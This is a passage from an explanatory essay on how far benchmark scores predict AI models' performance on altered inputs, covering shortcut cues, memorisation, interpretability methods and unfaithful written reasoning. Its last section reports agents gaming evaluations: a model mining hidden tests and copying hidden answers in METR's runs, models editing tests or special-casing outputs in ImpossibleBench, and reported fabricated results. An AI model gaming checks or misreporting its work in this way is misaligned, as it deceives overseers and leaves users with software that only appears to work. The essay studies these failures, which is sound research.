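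Testing on a second dataset may not identify the best model either, even when the dataset ranks models well overall. Štefánik and colleagues studied question-answering models, including five of the 30 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Rankings by dataset score and by reliance on cues were fairly similar for the weaker models but less similar for the best ones. The ranking on one dataset, NewsQA, had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking by reliance on cues, slightly higher than that of SQuAD's own test. But the top model on NewsQA was not the most robust.

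### Altered tests of language models

Researchers can measure the drop in scores directly by altering test items and giving them to the same model. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this for models of the GPT-4 generation in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, using a collection of tests called Shortcut Suite. Most of the items ask whether one sentence implies another, as in the experiments with BERT.

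GPT-4 scored 85.6% on ordinary items. It also scored 100% on the kind of item that had misled the 100 copies of BERT, in which the two sentences shared their words but the first didn't imply the second. But when the researchers added an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence, GPT-4 scored 54.3%. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a much weaker model, scored 54.3% on the ordinary items, 31 points below GPT-4, and 54.6% on the altered ones, about the same as GPT-4.

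The altered items partly explain this result. The first sentence doesn't mention colours, so a careful reader might answer that it doesn't settle whether the second is true. The weaker model's stability doesn't show much skill either. On two of the suite's other sets, it correctly rejected 6% or fewer of the false implications, so it was accepting nearly everything. These results are old, but they show that progress on one known cue doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

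Some newer models with equal test scores still differ just as sharply when the inputs change. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) took 684 short Python programs from a benchmark in which models predict a program's output, and gave each program ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.1% with the original inputs. With the new ones, Gemini scored 99.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 79.6%. Gemini correctly predicted the output for every input on 97% of the programs, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2.

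The new inputs can't have been much harder in general, because Gemini did equally well on them and the smaller GPT-5 Nano went only from 96.8% to 96.6%. GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76% when the researchers renamed the variables in the programs. When they instead changed the instructions, asking models to track data types and errors, GPT-5.2's gap closed because its score on the original inputs fell to 76%, the same as its score on the new ones.

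GPT-5.2 scored between 76% and 80% in all these variations, and 99% only when the programs, inputs and instructions were all original. Having seen the benchmark in training could explain the gap, but these experiments don't establish the cause. GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored 99.1% on the original test, so nobody could have predicted the difference between them from those scores.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps using software tools. It used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers a range of software applications. The researchers removed information, added irrelevant information or made some of the existing information false, while keeping each task solvable.

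| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |

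On Toolathlon, the rank correlation between the ten models' original and altered scores is 0.98, so the original scores predicted the ranking almost perfectly. But the size of the drop differed widely between models. Claude Opus 5 lost 12% of its original score, while GLM-5.2 lost 56%. The invented table shows the same pattern. On APEX-Agents the ranking was less stable, with a correlation of 0.65, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from first place to seventh.

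The original scores are imprecise because they come from only 25 tasks. A score of 88% has a margin of error of about 13 points. A lucky original score makes the later drop look larger, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 41 points. The drops by themselves are not evidence of shortcuts, since a model using the intended method may also fail if given false instructions.

More capable models tended to lose less of their score when conditions changed, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant with ten models. DeepSeek's two models differed by one point on a general capability index, yet one lost 4% of its APEX-Agents score and the other lost 47%. Robustness also did not appear to be a general trait, because the models that lost the least on one benchmark were often not those that lost the least on the other.

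Losses were smaller in other recent tests. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 88.7% on the original science tasks and 83.2% after 13 kinds of alteration. *Brittlebench* (2026) covers smaller changes to multiple-choice questions, such as typing errors and rewordings. Across four groups of changes, the average drop ranged from 0.4 to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.8 to 9.3 for GPT-5. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same. For instance, when common words were removed from prompts without worked examples, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the original.

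### Scores earned partly by recall

In February 2026 OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models fix problems in real software. OpenAI's audit found that some of the problems were in models' training data.

In the earlier formula, memory acts like a cue that is always right on the test. For someone with new tasks, the useful figure is the model's accuracy on the items it hasn't memorised, and a score of 80% is compatible with very different values of it:

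| Share of items answered from memory | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 33% |

If a model recalls a modest share of the test answers from training, its score is only a little worse at predicting performance under changed conditions, but a large share makes the score nearly useless for this purpose. Recall also distorts comparisons between models, because two models with the same score may have seen different amounts of the test.

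But a model may not need to remember a question it has seen to answer it correctly. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models questions from medical exams. To estimate what the models had memorised, they showed each one only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, but were no less accurate on the ones they couldn't reconstruct. If reconstruction is a fair sign of memory, recall added little to their scores.

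Reconstructing a question from its answer options is an imperfect sign that a model has seen it before, as Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge. A model may work out the question from distinctive options, as in the choices-only tests, and failing to reconstruct a question doesn't prove that the model never saw it. The test format made a much bigger difference than leaked questions did. When the researchers withheld the options and asked for free-form answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, a drop that a check for leaked questions alone would have missed.

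A model's score can be unstable even on unpublished questions, which it can't have memorized. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, kept them private and gave them to 38 models. On average, the models got 58.7% right. Adding a passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed, typically about 37 words long, lowered their scores by an average of 12.3 points. The largest drop was 27.3 points, and only one model's score didn't fall. Models that reason by default lost as much as those that can't. This is a single-author working paper, and another language model graded the answers, although a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

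### What is new to a model trained on the web

Miller and colleagues knew which pictures most of their models had trained on, so they could say exactly what had changed. This was harder for models first trained on other data. The researchers tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10. Training gave these models no advantage on the original test pictures over the newer ones, and their accuracy on the two sets was closer than the usual line would predict. They still did somewhat worse on the newer pictures, which suggests that those pictures were harder, as well as less familiar to models trained on CIFAR-10.

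People outside the company that trains a general-purpose model rarely know what was in its training data, which is so broad that almost any public test will resemble part of it. A recently written question may not be new to the model, since this year's examination may closely follow last year's. Even a private problem may be of a very familiar type.

Testers can vary how familiar the content is while keeping the reasoning the same. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs tasks about real facts with tasks of identical structure about invented ones. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the invented versions. The models rarely gave the real-world answer to an invented task, so they weren't simply repeating what they remembered. The cause of the drop is still unknown.

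This matters to anyone who asks a model about their own company's accounts. The names and figures may appear nowhere on the web, so the request is more like the invented version, even if the accounting is routine. A question about a famous company's published accounts is closer to the version with real facts. The same benchmark score could be a good guide to the model's performance on the famous company's accounts but too high for the private ones.

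For such a model, it is therefore more practical to define a shift by comparing people's requests with the test items than with the training data. A tester can see whether the requests are longer, lack answer options or mention unfamiliar names. She can't test every difference, and she can't tell from a list which will affect a particular model. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro received the same new inputs, but only one got worse.

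## Whether knowing the route improves the prediction

On the route view, someone who had studied how GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro worked could have predicted that only GPT-5.2 would do worse when the Python programs got new inputs. The researchers who compared the two models didn't test this, but others have run roughly similar experiments on different models.

### Following a variable inside the model

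The most direct attempt is Huang, Tao and colleagues' *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They used a model's internal states to predict whether its answers to altered questions would be right.

The researchers began with tasks where earlier work had established at least part of how models reach the answer. In one, the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were working at the office. Anna decided to give a book to" and must complete it with the name that isn't repeated. On ordinary sentences, the model works out the position of that name (here, second), then gives the name in that position. The position is a causal variable, meaning that changing it changes the answer.

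Huang and colleagues look for where the model stores the position by copying part of its internal state from one run into another. Suppose the unrepeated name comes second in sentence A and first in sentence B. If the part copied from the run on A into the run on B holds the position, the model should answer B with B's second name. The researchers use a search procedure to find the part of the state that produces this effect most reliably.

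They then give the model an altered sentence, for example one with the names of ancient Chinese poets. The model's answer implies a position, and they want to know whether it found that position in the usual way. They copy the same part of its state into runs on ordinary sentences that it had answered correctly. They predict that the answer to the altered sentence is right if those runs now produce the names at the implied position, and wrong otherwise. They call this counterfactual simulation.

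The other four tasks were to say whether a price lies between two limits, to name the country a city is in, to answer MMLU questions, and to follow an instruction to pretend not to know about Harry Potter. The researchers altered each task in two ways that left the right method unchanged but made the model less accurate. Rewording the task about names, for instance, cut accuracy from 98% to 71%.

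They compared counterfactual simulation with two older approaches. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own output. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal state, whether or not the part it uses affects the answer. They scored each approach by AUC, as in the X-ray study, here measuring how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones.

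The table gives the AUC on ordinary inputs and then on altered ones, using the better-scoring version of a method where there were several.

| Task | Alteration | Confidence | Probe on the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name | Chinese names | 0.94, then 0.77 | 0.82, then 0.61 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Price between limits | Another currency | 0.80, then 0.63 | 0.96, then 0.63 | 0.91, then 0.86 |
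| Country of a city | Different worked examples | 0.84, then 0.74 | 0.90, then 0.86 | 0.92, then 0.93 |
| MMLU | An extra, misleading option | 0.81, then 0.77 | 0.80, then 0.69 | 0.79, then 0.81 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.68, then 0.74 | 0.94, then 0.65 | 0.92, then 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten alterations, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved AUC by an average of 13.84% over the earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on ordinary inputs, where the probe did better on three of the five tasks.

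The probes also seem to have relied on shortcuts. Many parts of the internal state correlate with right answers on ordinary inputs, and a probe can pick up any of them. Few still did after the alterations, and most of those helped to cause the answer. When the researchers reworded the task about names, the probe's AUC fell to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

Knowing the route also helped more as conditions became less ordinary. In one version of the city task, the model saw two worked examples from a single country and then had to name the country of a city in a different one. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.74, but the AUC for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

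This is good evidence that the route contains information about failures that the model's confidence doesn't. It is weaker evidence that knowing the route helps in choosing a model. The method reads the model's state while it answers the altered question, so it indicates whether to trust that answer. A buyer can't use it to predict which of two models will fail, and the study didn't compare models with equal scores.

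The method could still be useful to a buyer because it needs no answer key for the altered inputs. A buyer with 1,000 unmarked requests from her own office could estimate how often a model leaves its usual route on them. She would have to calibrate the method first, since AUC measures only how well the method ranks answers.

She would also need access to the model's internals, which people outside the company rarely have for a frontier model. Most of the results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and the researchers lacked the computing power to run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model. Most importantly, someone must already know how the model solves the task. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, but the researchers could use only the mechanism for selecting an answer option, and the gain on MMLU was correspondingly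 small.

One detail from the price task supports the outcome view. The model seems to skip checking the upper limit when the price is already below the lower one. This can't produce a wrong answer, so a skipped step isn't enough to show that a model's route is unreliable.

### The rules that models state

Beger and colleagues used an easier method to find the route: they asked the models for it. They used grid puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC and sorted the models' stated rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the worked examples in some other way, like the rules described earlier that depended on how the colours were numbered. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. When four people classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on about 85% of the rules on average.

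The models could run Python code, and saw the grids either as text or as images. There were 480 test grids.

| Solver and format | Right grids | Intended rule, all grids | Unintended rule, right grids only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 57% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 57% | 10% |
| o3, images | 29% | 40% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 24% | 4% |
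| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 14% | 6% |
| People, images | 73% | not collected | 4% |

On text, Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3, although it scored about 20 points lower. Formatting explains some of this gap, since Claude's score rises from 55% to 59% if grids in the wrong format are accepted.

The figures also allow a rough test of whether models fail more often when they state an unintended rule. Both kinds of rule fit the worked examples, but an unintended rule may fail on the test grid, which is a new case. On text, o3 got the test grid right 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and 55% when it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Beger and colleagues don't report these percentages, but they can be calculated from the ones in their paper.

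The gap is large, but part of it follows from the definitions. An intended rule gives the right grid whenever the model applies it properly, because the designers used that rule to make the answer. The 55% figure is more informative because it shows that o3's unintended rules worked on one new case about half the time. Difficulty may also explain some of the gap, if hard puzzles lead models both to odd rules and to mistakes. If the people who classified the rules knew which grids were right, that could also have influenced their classifications.

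Trying a stated rule on more grids would have been a better test, but the researchers did not do this. One of their examples suggests what they might have found. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude had to find the shape at the bottom of the pile. Its rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it, which works when the shapes on top hide much of the one below. The rule gave the right answer and would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. But it would pick the wrong shape if the bottom one were solid and barely covered and one above it were thin and sprawling, and testing on the puzzle's own grids would not reveal this.

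With images, by contrast, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so their scores understated their grasp of the rules. Even when it stated the intended rule, o3 produced the right grid only about half the time, and Gemini only about a fifth of the time, largely because the models misread the images. Someone who judged the models only by their stated rules would have trusted them too much.

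A model's route could also change from one attempt to the next. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the grids, and its rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of them. Any two runs agreed 66% to 71% of the time. People classifying identical rules agreed 85% of the time, so at least some of the variation must have come from the models. The overall share of each class hardly changed between runs. Estimating how often a model uses a kind of rule therefore makes more sense than asking which rule it uses on a given puzzle.

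The stated rules did lead to one useful prediction. Many of them relied on the numbers that stood for colours, so the researchers guessed that models had become too dependent on those numbers. To test this, they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" and gave the same kind of puzzle to a newer model, GPT-5.2. On ARC-AGI-1, a related and better-known set of puzzles, its score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The experiment was preliminary and doesn't show whether symbols are simply harder than digits for a language model to handle.

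### Ten inputs for every puzzle

A model that has found the right rule for a puzzle should be able to apply it to more than one grid. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test inputs. The best open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test inputs right. It got at least one of the ten right on 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.2%.

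The figure for all ten is low, but it is higher than it would be if the model's successes were independent. With a 63.5% chance on every input, the model would get all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰) and almost never fail on all ten, whereas it failed on all ten in about 7% of the puzzles. So its successes cluster by puzzle, as one would expect if it had the right rule for some puzzles and not for others.

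That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that either had the rule or didn't would get all ten inputs right or none. Qwen3.5-27B got some right and some wrong on 70% of the puzzles. It may have found rules that worked on only some of the inputs, as the route view would suggest, or it may have found the right rule and made mistakes applying it. A model that always has the right rule but makes a mistake on one grid in ten will get all ten inputs right on only 35% of the puzzles. Differences in difficulty could also produce the clustering, since a puzzle with large, crowded grids is hard on every input, whichever rule the model uses.

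Mondorf and colleagues found some support for the idea of partial rules by training a much smaller model on the puzzles themselves. With three examples of each, it solved 18% of the test inputs and completed 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved 77% of the inputs and completed 58% of the puzzles. More examples rule out more of the unintended rules that happen to fit, but they also give the model more practice in applying the right one, so either effect could explain the improvement.

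The researchers also found that puzzles calling for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar internal states in Qwen3.5-27B even when the puzzles looked different. But they haven't shown that the model uses this structure to answer. Caution is warranted because, when Huang and colleagues used probes, internal states that merely correlated with right answers often stopped predicting them after a shift.

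The wrong answers would be more informative than the number of right ones. If a model is following a simpler rule, its mistakes should match the grids that rule produces, whereas random errors should show no such pattern. To check this, a researcher has to know which simpler rule to look for.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

One way to know the rule is to build it into the training task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small networks to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

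They trained two kinds of model with the same six-layer design. One received all the working so far. The other, which they call recursive, received only the part of the calculation it was working on and passed the result back when it finished. The researchers arranged the training data so that something in the full working always matched the final answer. In one case, it was a value returned by a calculation deep inside the expression, so a model with the full working only had to copy it.

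Both models scored 100% on new expressions of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between the copied value and the answer, the recursive model still got 87.3% right, while the model with the full view got 7.0%. The full-view model answered with the planted value 92.7% of the time, whereas random digits would have matched it only about 10% of the time.

They repeated this with five other signals, such as whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the working. Across all six signals, the model with the full view scored at least 99.7% before the link was broken and at most 14.7% afterwards. Its answers matched the planted signal in 70% to 99% of cases. The recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7% after the link was broken.

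Yang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple rules. Suppose a model has to recognise strings of zeros followed by an equal number of ones, and its training data contains every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only those two strings makes no mistakes in training and can be simpler than a rule that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

They also prove a more general result. Suppose a model has learned a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that looks only at the relevant part of the problem. Then the model will get at least one part wrong when it sees that part alone, even though it handled that part correctly during training. The proof explains why such failures occur, but it can't be used to forecast them in a frontier model, because nobody knows how to measure the length of the rule the model has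 learned.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that knowing the route improves the prediction. In the copying case, two models had the same score, but the researchers knew that the models differed in what they could rely on. From that, they could predict which model would fail and even which wrong answers it would give. But they had planted the signal themselves, so they didn't have to discover it. The models were also tiny and had learned a single task. A general-purpose model has seen many worked solutions in which copying an earlier value would give the wrong answer, so it has had far more reason to learn something else.

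### When written reasoning leaves out the route

People who test frontier models usually can't copy internal states or rearrange the training data. They can ask a model to explain its answer, or read whatever reasoning its developer makes available. The main difficulty is that this text may not describe how the model reached the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models that use a hint mention it in their reasoning. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. A model that switched to the hinted answer had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

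Suppose that a model relies on a cue for 40% of its answers, mentions the cue in a quarter of those answers, and never mentions it in the rest. A tester who counts mentions will conclude that the model uses the cue 10% of the time. If a given answer doesn't mention the cue, the chance that the model used it falls only from 40% to 33%. The lack of a mention is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't take a shortcut, although a mention is fairly good evidence that it did.

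Many of the reasoning steps that some open models write also have little effect on their answers, according to a finding reported in Quanta Magazine. A tester who reads the reasoning may therefore be impressed by an unimportant step and miss what led to the answer.

Beger and colleagues addressed part of this problem by checking whether each stated rule matched the grid the model had produced. On text, 92% to 98% did. When the grid is right, a match is only weak evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because the intended rule and an unintended one that happened to work produce the same grid, so the model could have used one and stated the other. A match is stronger evidence when the grid is wrong. About half of o3's wrong grids on text came with an unintended rule, and that rule usually explains the particular mistake.

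The strategies that models describe when they answer without seeing the question raise the same doubt.

Still, the text can help a forecaster even if it doesn't faithfully record what happened inside the model. On the test grid, o3's success differed by 41 points depending on the class of rule it stated.

Testers can also learn about the route without relying on the model's explanation. *PotARCin* (2026), a newer benchmark from some of the researchers who classified the stated rules, treats each grid puzzle as a small skill. The usual test checks only whether a model can use that skill to produce the output grid. *PotARCin* tests competence with the rule in five ways, with material that includes deliberately corrupted pairs of grids, to expose gaps that a correct output grid can hide. In the hint experiment, the researchers knew that the model had used the hint because removing it changed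 the answer. They needed the model's text only to check whether it mentioned using the hint.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies shows whether knowing the routes two equally good frontier models take would improve a forecast of how well they will do under new conditions, though an experiment could test this directly.

Researchers would choose several models, or versions of one model, with nearly the same score on a large test. They would then measure how much each one relies on a list of cues by changing the cues in test questions and counting how often the answers change. This gives an estimate of s, the share of answers that depend on a cue, without questioning the model about itself. A developer could add evidence from the model's internals.

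A separate group would choose the changed conditions in advance, without seeing those measurements. Otherwise, the group could easily pick changes that happened to confirm the forecasts. The group would also have to check that the new questions were no harder for someone using the intended method, perhaps by giving both versions to people.

Three groups of forecasters would predict each model's loss of accuracy before anyone ran the new tests. The first would see only the model's scores, including those on other benchmarks. The second would also see samples of its written reasoning, and the third would get the measurements of cues. If the third group made clearly smaller errors than the first, the route view would pass this test. If all three did equally well, outcome scoring would be enough, at least for changes of the kind tested. Comparing the second group with the first would show whether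 reading the written reasoning helps, despite what it leaves out.

The forecast is too easy if the new test closely resembles the original measurement. If researchers measure how far a model relies on overlapping words, and the new test is another set of sentences with misleading overlap, they have more or less run the new test already. The forecast should concern a less similar task, such as summarizing contracts in which two clauses use the same words but impose different duties. That forecast could easily fail, because the experiments with copies of BERT showed that a model's result on one test of this kind can be a poor guide to its result on another.

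The experiment should also include some changes that leave every measured cue intact. For these changes, the measurements predict no difference between the models. If the models that rely most on the cues still lose more accuracy, s may just be a sign of a weaker model, and the route would not explain the losses.

The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose one model follows a cue on 30% of questions and another on 20%, and the cue's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. By the earlier formula, the first model should lose 4.5 points more than the second. With 1,000 questions and accuracy of around 80%, the standard error of the difference between the models is about 1.8 points, so a gap of 4.5 points would be detectable. With 25 tasks, the number the study of agents used from each benchmark, the standard error would be about 11 points and the gap would be too small to detect. The researchers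 would need a similar number of ordinary questions to be sure that the models were equally accurate before the cue changed.

Developers are best placed to do this because they can examine a model's internals and may have several versions from different stages of training that score about the same. Outsiders could use models already on sale to do everything except examine the internals. In either case, the result would apply only to cues that somebody had thought to measure.

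## Agents that pass the test without doing the task

A model that only answers questions can exploit clues in the questions. An agent can also act on its surroundings, which sometimes include the test itself. Testers usually grade an agent only on the final outcome, such as whether its program passes a set of automatic checks.

### Three ways to get the same pass

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that calculates customers' bills, and the repaired program passes every check.

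The program might still produce wrong bills, because the agent has written special cases for the few bills that the checks use. The outcome the company graded isn't the one it wanted. This is wrong on both views. On the outcome view, the company should have checked more bills. On the route view, anyone who had seen how the agent wrote the program would have known, without checking more bills, that it would fail.

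The program might instead work perfectly even though the agent used forbidden means, such as reading a customer database that the company had told it to leave alone. Nothing is wrong here under the strict version of the outcome view. The results version also counts the consequences of the agent's route. A search for six primes leaves nothing behind except the answer, but an agent that reads private records may copy them somewhere that other people can see, which is also a bad result. If no harm follows, the agent's conduct is acceptable under the results version but still objectionable under the route view, because an agent that ignored one prohibition may ignore another when more is at stake.

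Or the agent might have used an unexpected but acceptable method. Suppose the test's author thought the tax formula was wrong, but the agent found that the formula was fine and the table of tax rates was out of date. The agent gets full credit under the outcome view. It should also get full credit under the route view, even though the method was unexpected, unless there is reason to think the repair will stop working.

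The checks return the same result each time. To tell these agents apart, the company needs either better checks or a record of what each agent did.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long a human expert needs, not how long the model runs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators estimate the human time for each task in a collection of software tasks, run the model on those tasks, and fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

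GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to pass METR's tests by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it treated these runs.

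| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and the same set of runs. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The choice of estimate also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

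A few runs can change the result greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent succeeds on 85% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve fitted to those two points, using the logarithm of task length, crosses 50% at 12 hours. If the tester reclassifies a quarter of the 16-hour runs as successes, the success rate on those tasks rises to 70% and the curve crosses 50% at about 226 hours, 14 times the length of the longest task the agent attempted. The data is also thinnest for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) noted that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

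METR has to look at how the model got its result to reclassify a run, so the choice between 11.3 and 270 hours is a judgment about the model's method. Someone who holds the outcome view might reply that METR was still judging outcomes, because nobody wants a program that merely exploits information about the tests. That is a good reply if the program fails on everything else. It is less convincing in the case of the hidden source code, because an answer copied from a correct solution may well be correct. The objection is then to the method, because copying won't work on the next task, where there is no solution to copy.

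METR's standard rule of counting cheats as failures isn't obviously right either. Suppose that on some task a model passes honestly in three runs out of ten, fails in four and cheats successfully in three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 43% if the tester discards them and 60% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures assumes that the model would have failed those three runs if it had kept to the rules. Discarding them assumes that it would have done about as well as in the other seven. Counting them as successes is right only for someone who cares about getting past the checks.

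Nobody knows which assumption fits GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of 11.3 hours could be too low, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have done honestly, just as models sometimes guessed at science problems they could have solved. It could also be too high, because METR may have missed some of the cheating.

METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. This is reasonable, but it relies on scores from tests in which the model may also have cheated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a record score of 88.8 on one coding benchmark while acknowledging in its own safety document that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. Nobody has shown that cheating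 contributed to the record.

GPT-5.6 Sol may not have been the first model with this problem. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count. If those figures are right, the choice of rule mattered much less for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

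METR had to decide run by run whether the model had cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this work by taking coding tasks that come with a written description and automatic tests, and altering the tests to contradict the description. For instance, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of the tests requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. Any program that passes has violated the description, so the pass rate serves as the cheating rate.

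The tasks were 103 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified. Each task came in two versions. In the one-off version, a single test was changed to require a wrong output. In the conflicting version, the original test was kept alongside a copy that required a different output, so no program could pass both without cheating. For the software repairs, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original solution still passed.

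GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting repairs and o3 on 49%. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote programs that behaved differently when tested, or that made a wrong output count as a match. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

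The researchers also tried four prompts, from loose to strict. On the original puzzles, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% under the strictest prompt, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. This is another example of underspecification, because GPT-5's score on the original puzzles was about the same whether the prompt led it to cheat on 92% of the conflicting ones or 1%.

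The loosest prompt asked the models to pass all the tests. The next prompt left that request out, and both models still cheated more than 85% of the time, so they weren't cheating only because they had been asked to pass.

A cheating rate measured on impossible tasks is evidence of what models do when honest work fails. It can't be assumed to hold for ordinary tasks, which a model can often pass honestly. But models cheated on some ordinary tasks too. Zhong and colleagues used other models to look for cheating in successful runs on the unaltered benchmarks, then read some of the flagged runs and found that most of those did involve cheating.

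The models in that study date from 2025, and some newer ones cheat much less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a startup that tests models for safety, on how often models exploit gaps in an evaluation instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI did so only 0.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic 4.1%. The rates were far higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google DeepMind (62.8%) and Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI (50.9%). These rates aren't comparable with those in *ImpossibleBench*, which used different scenarios, but developers can evidently lower the rate, though not all of them have.

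### Whether a better specification is enough

Defenders of the outcome view can reply that cheating doesn't reliably get users what they want. If a program passes the tests but doesn't work, they would say, the tests were bad, and the remedy is to specify the outcome better, which doesn't require studying how the agent passed them.

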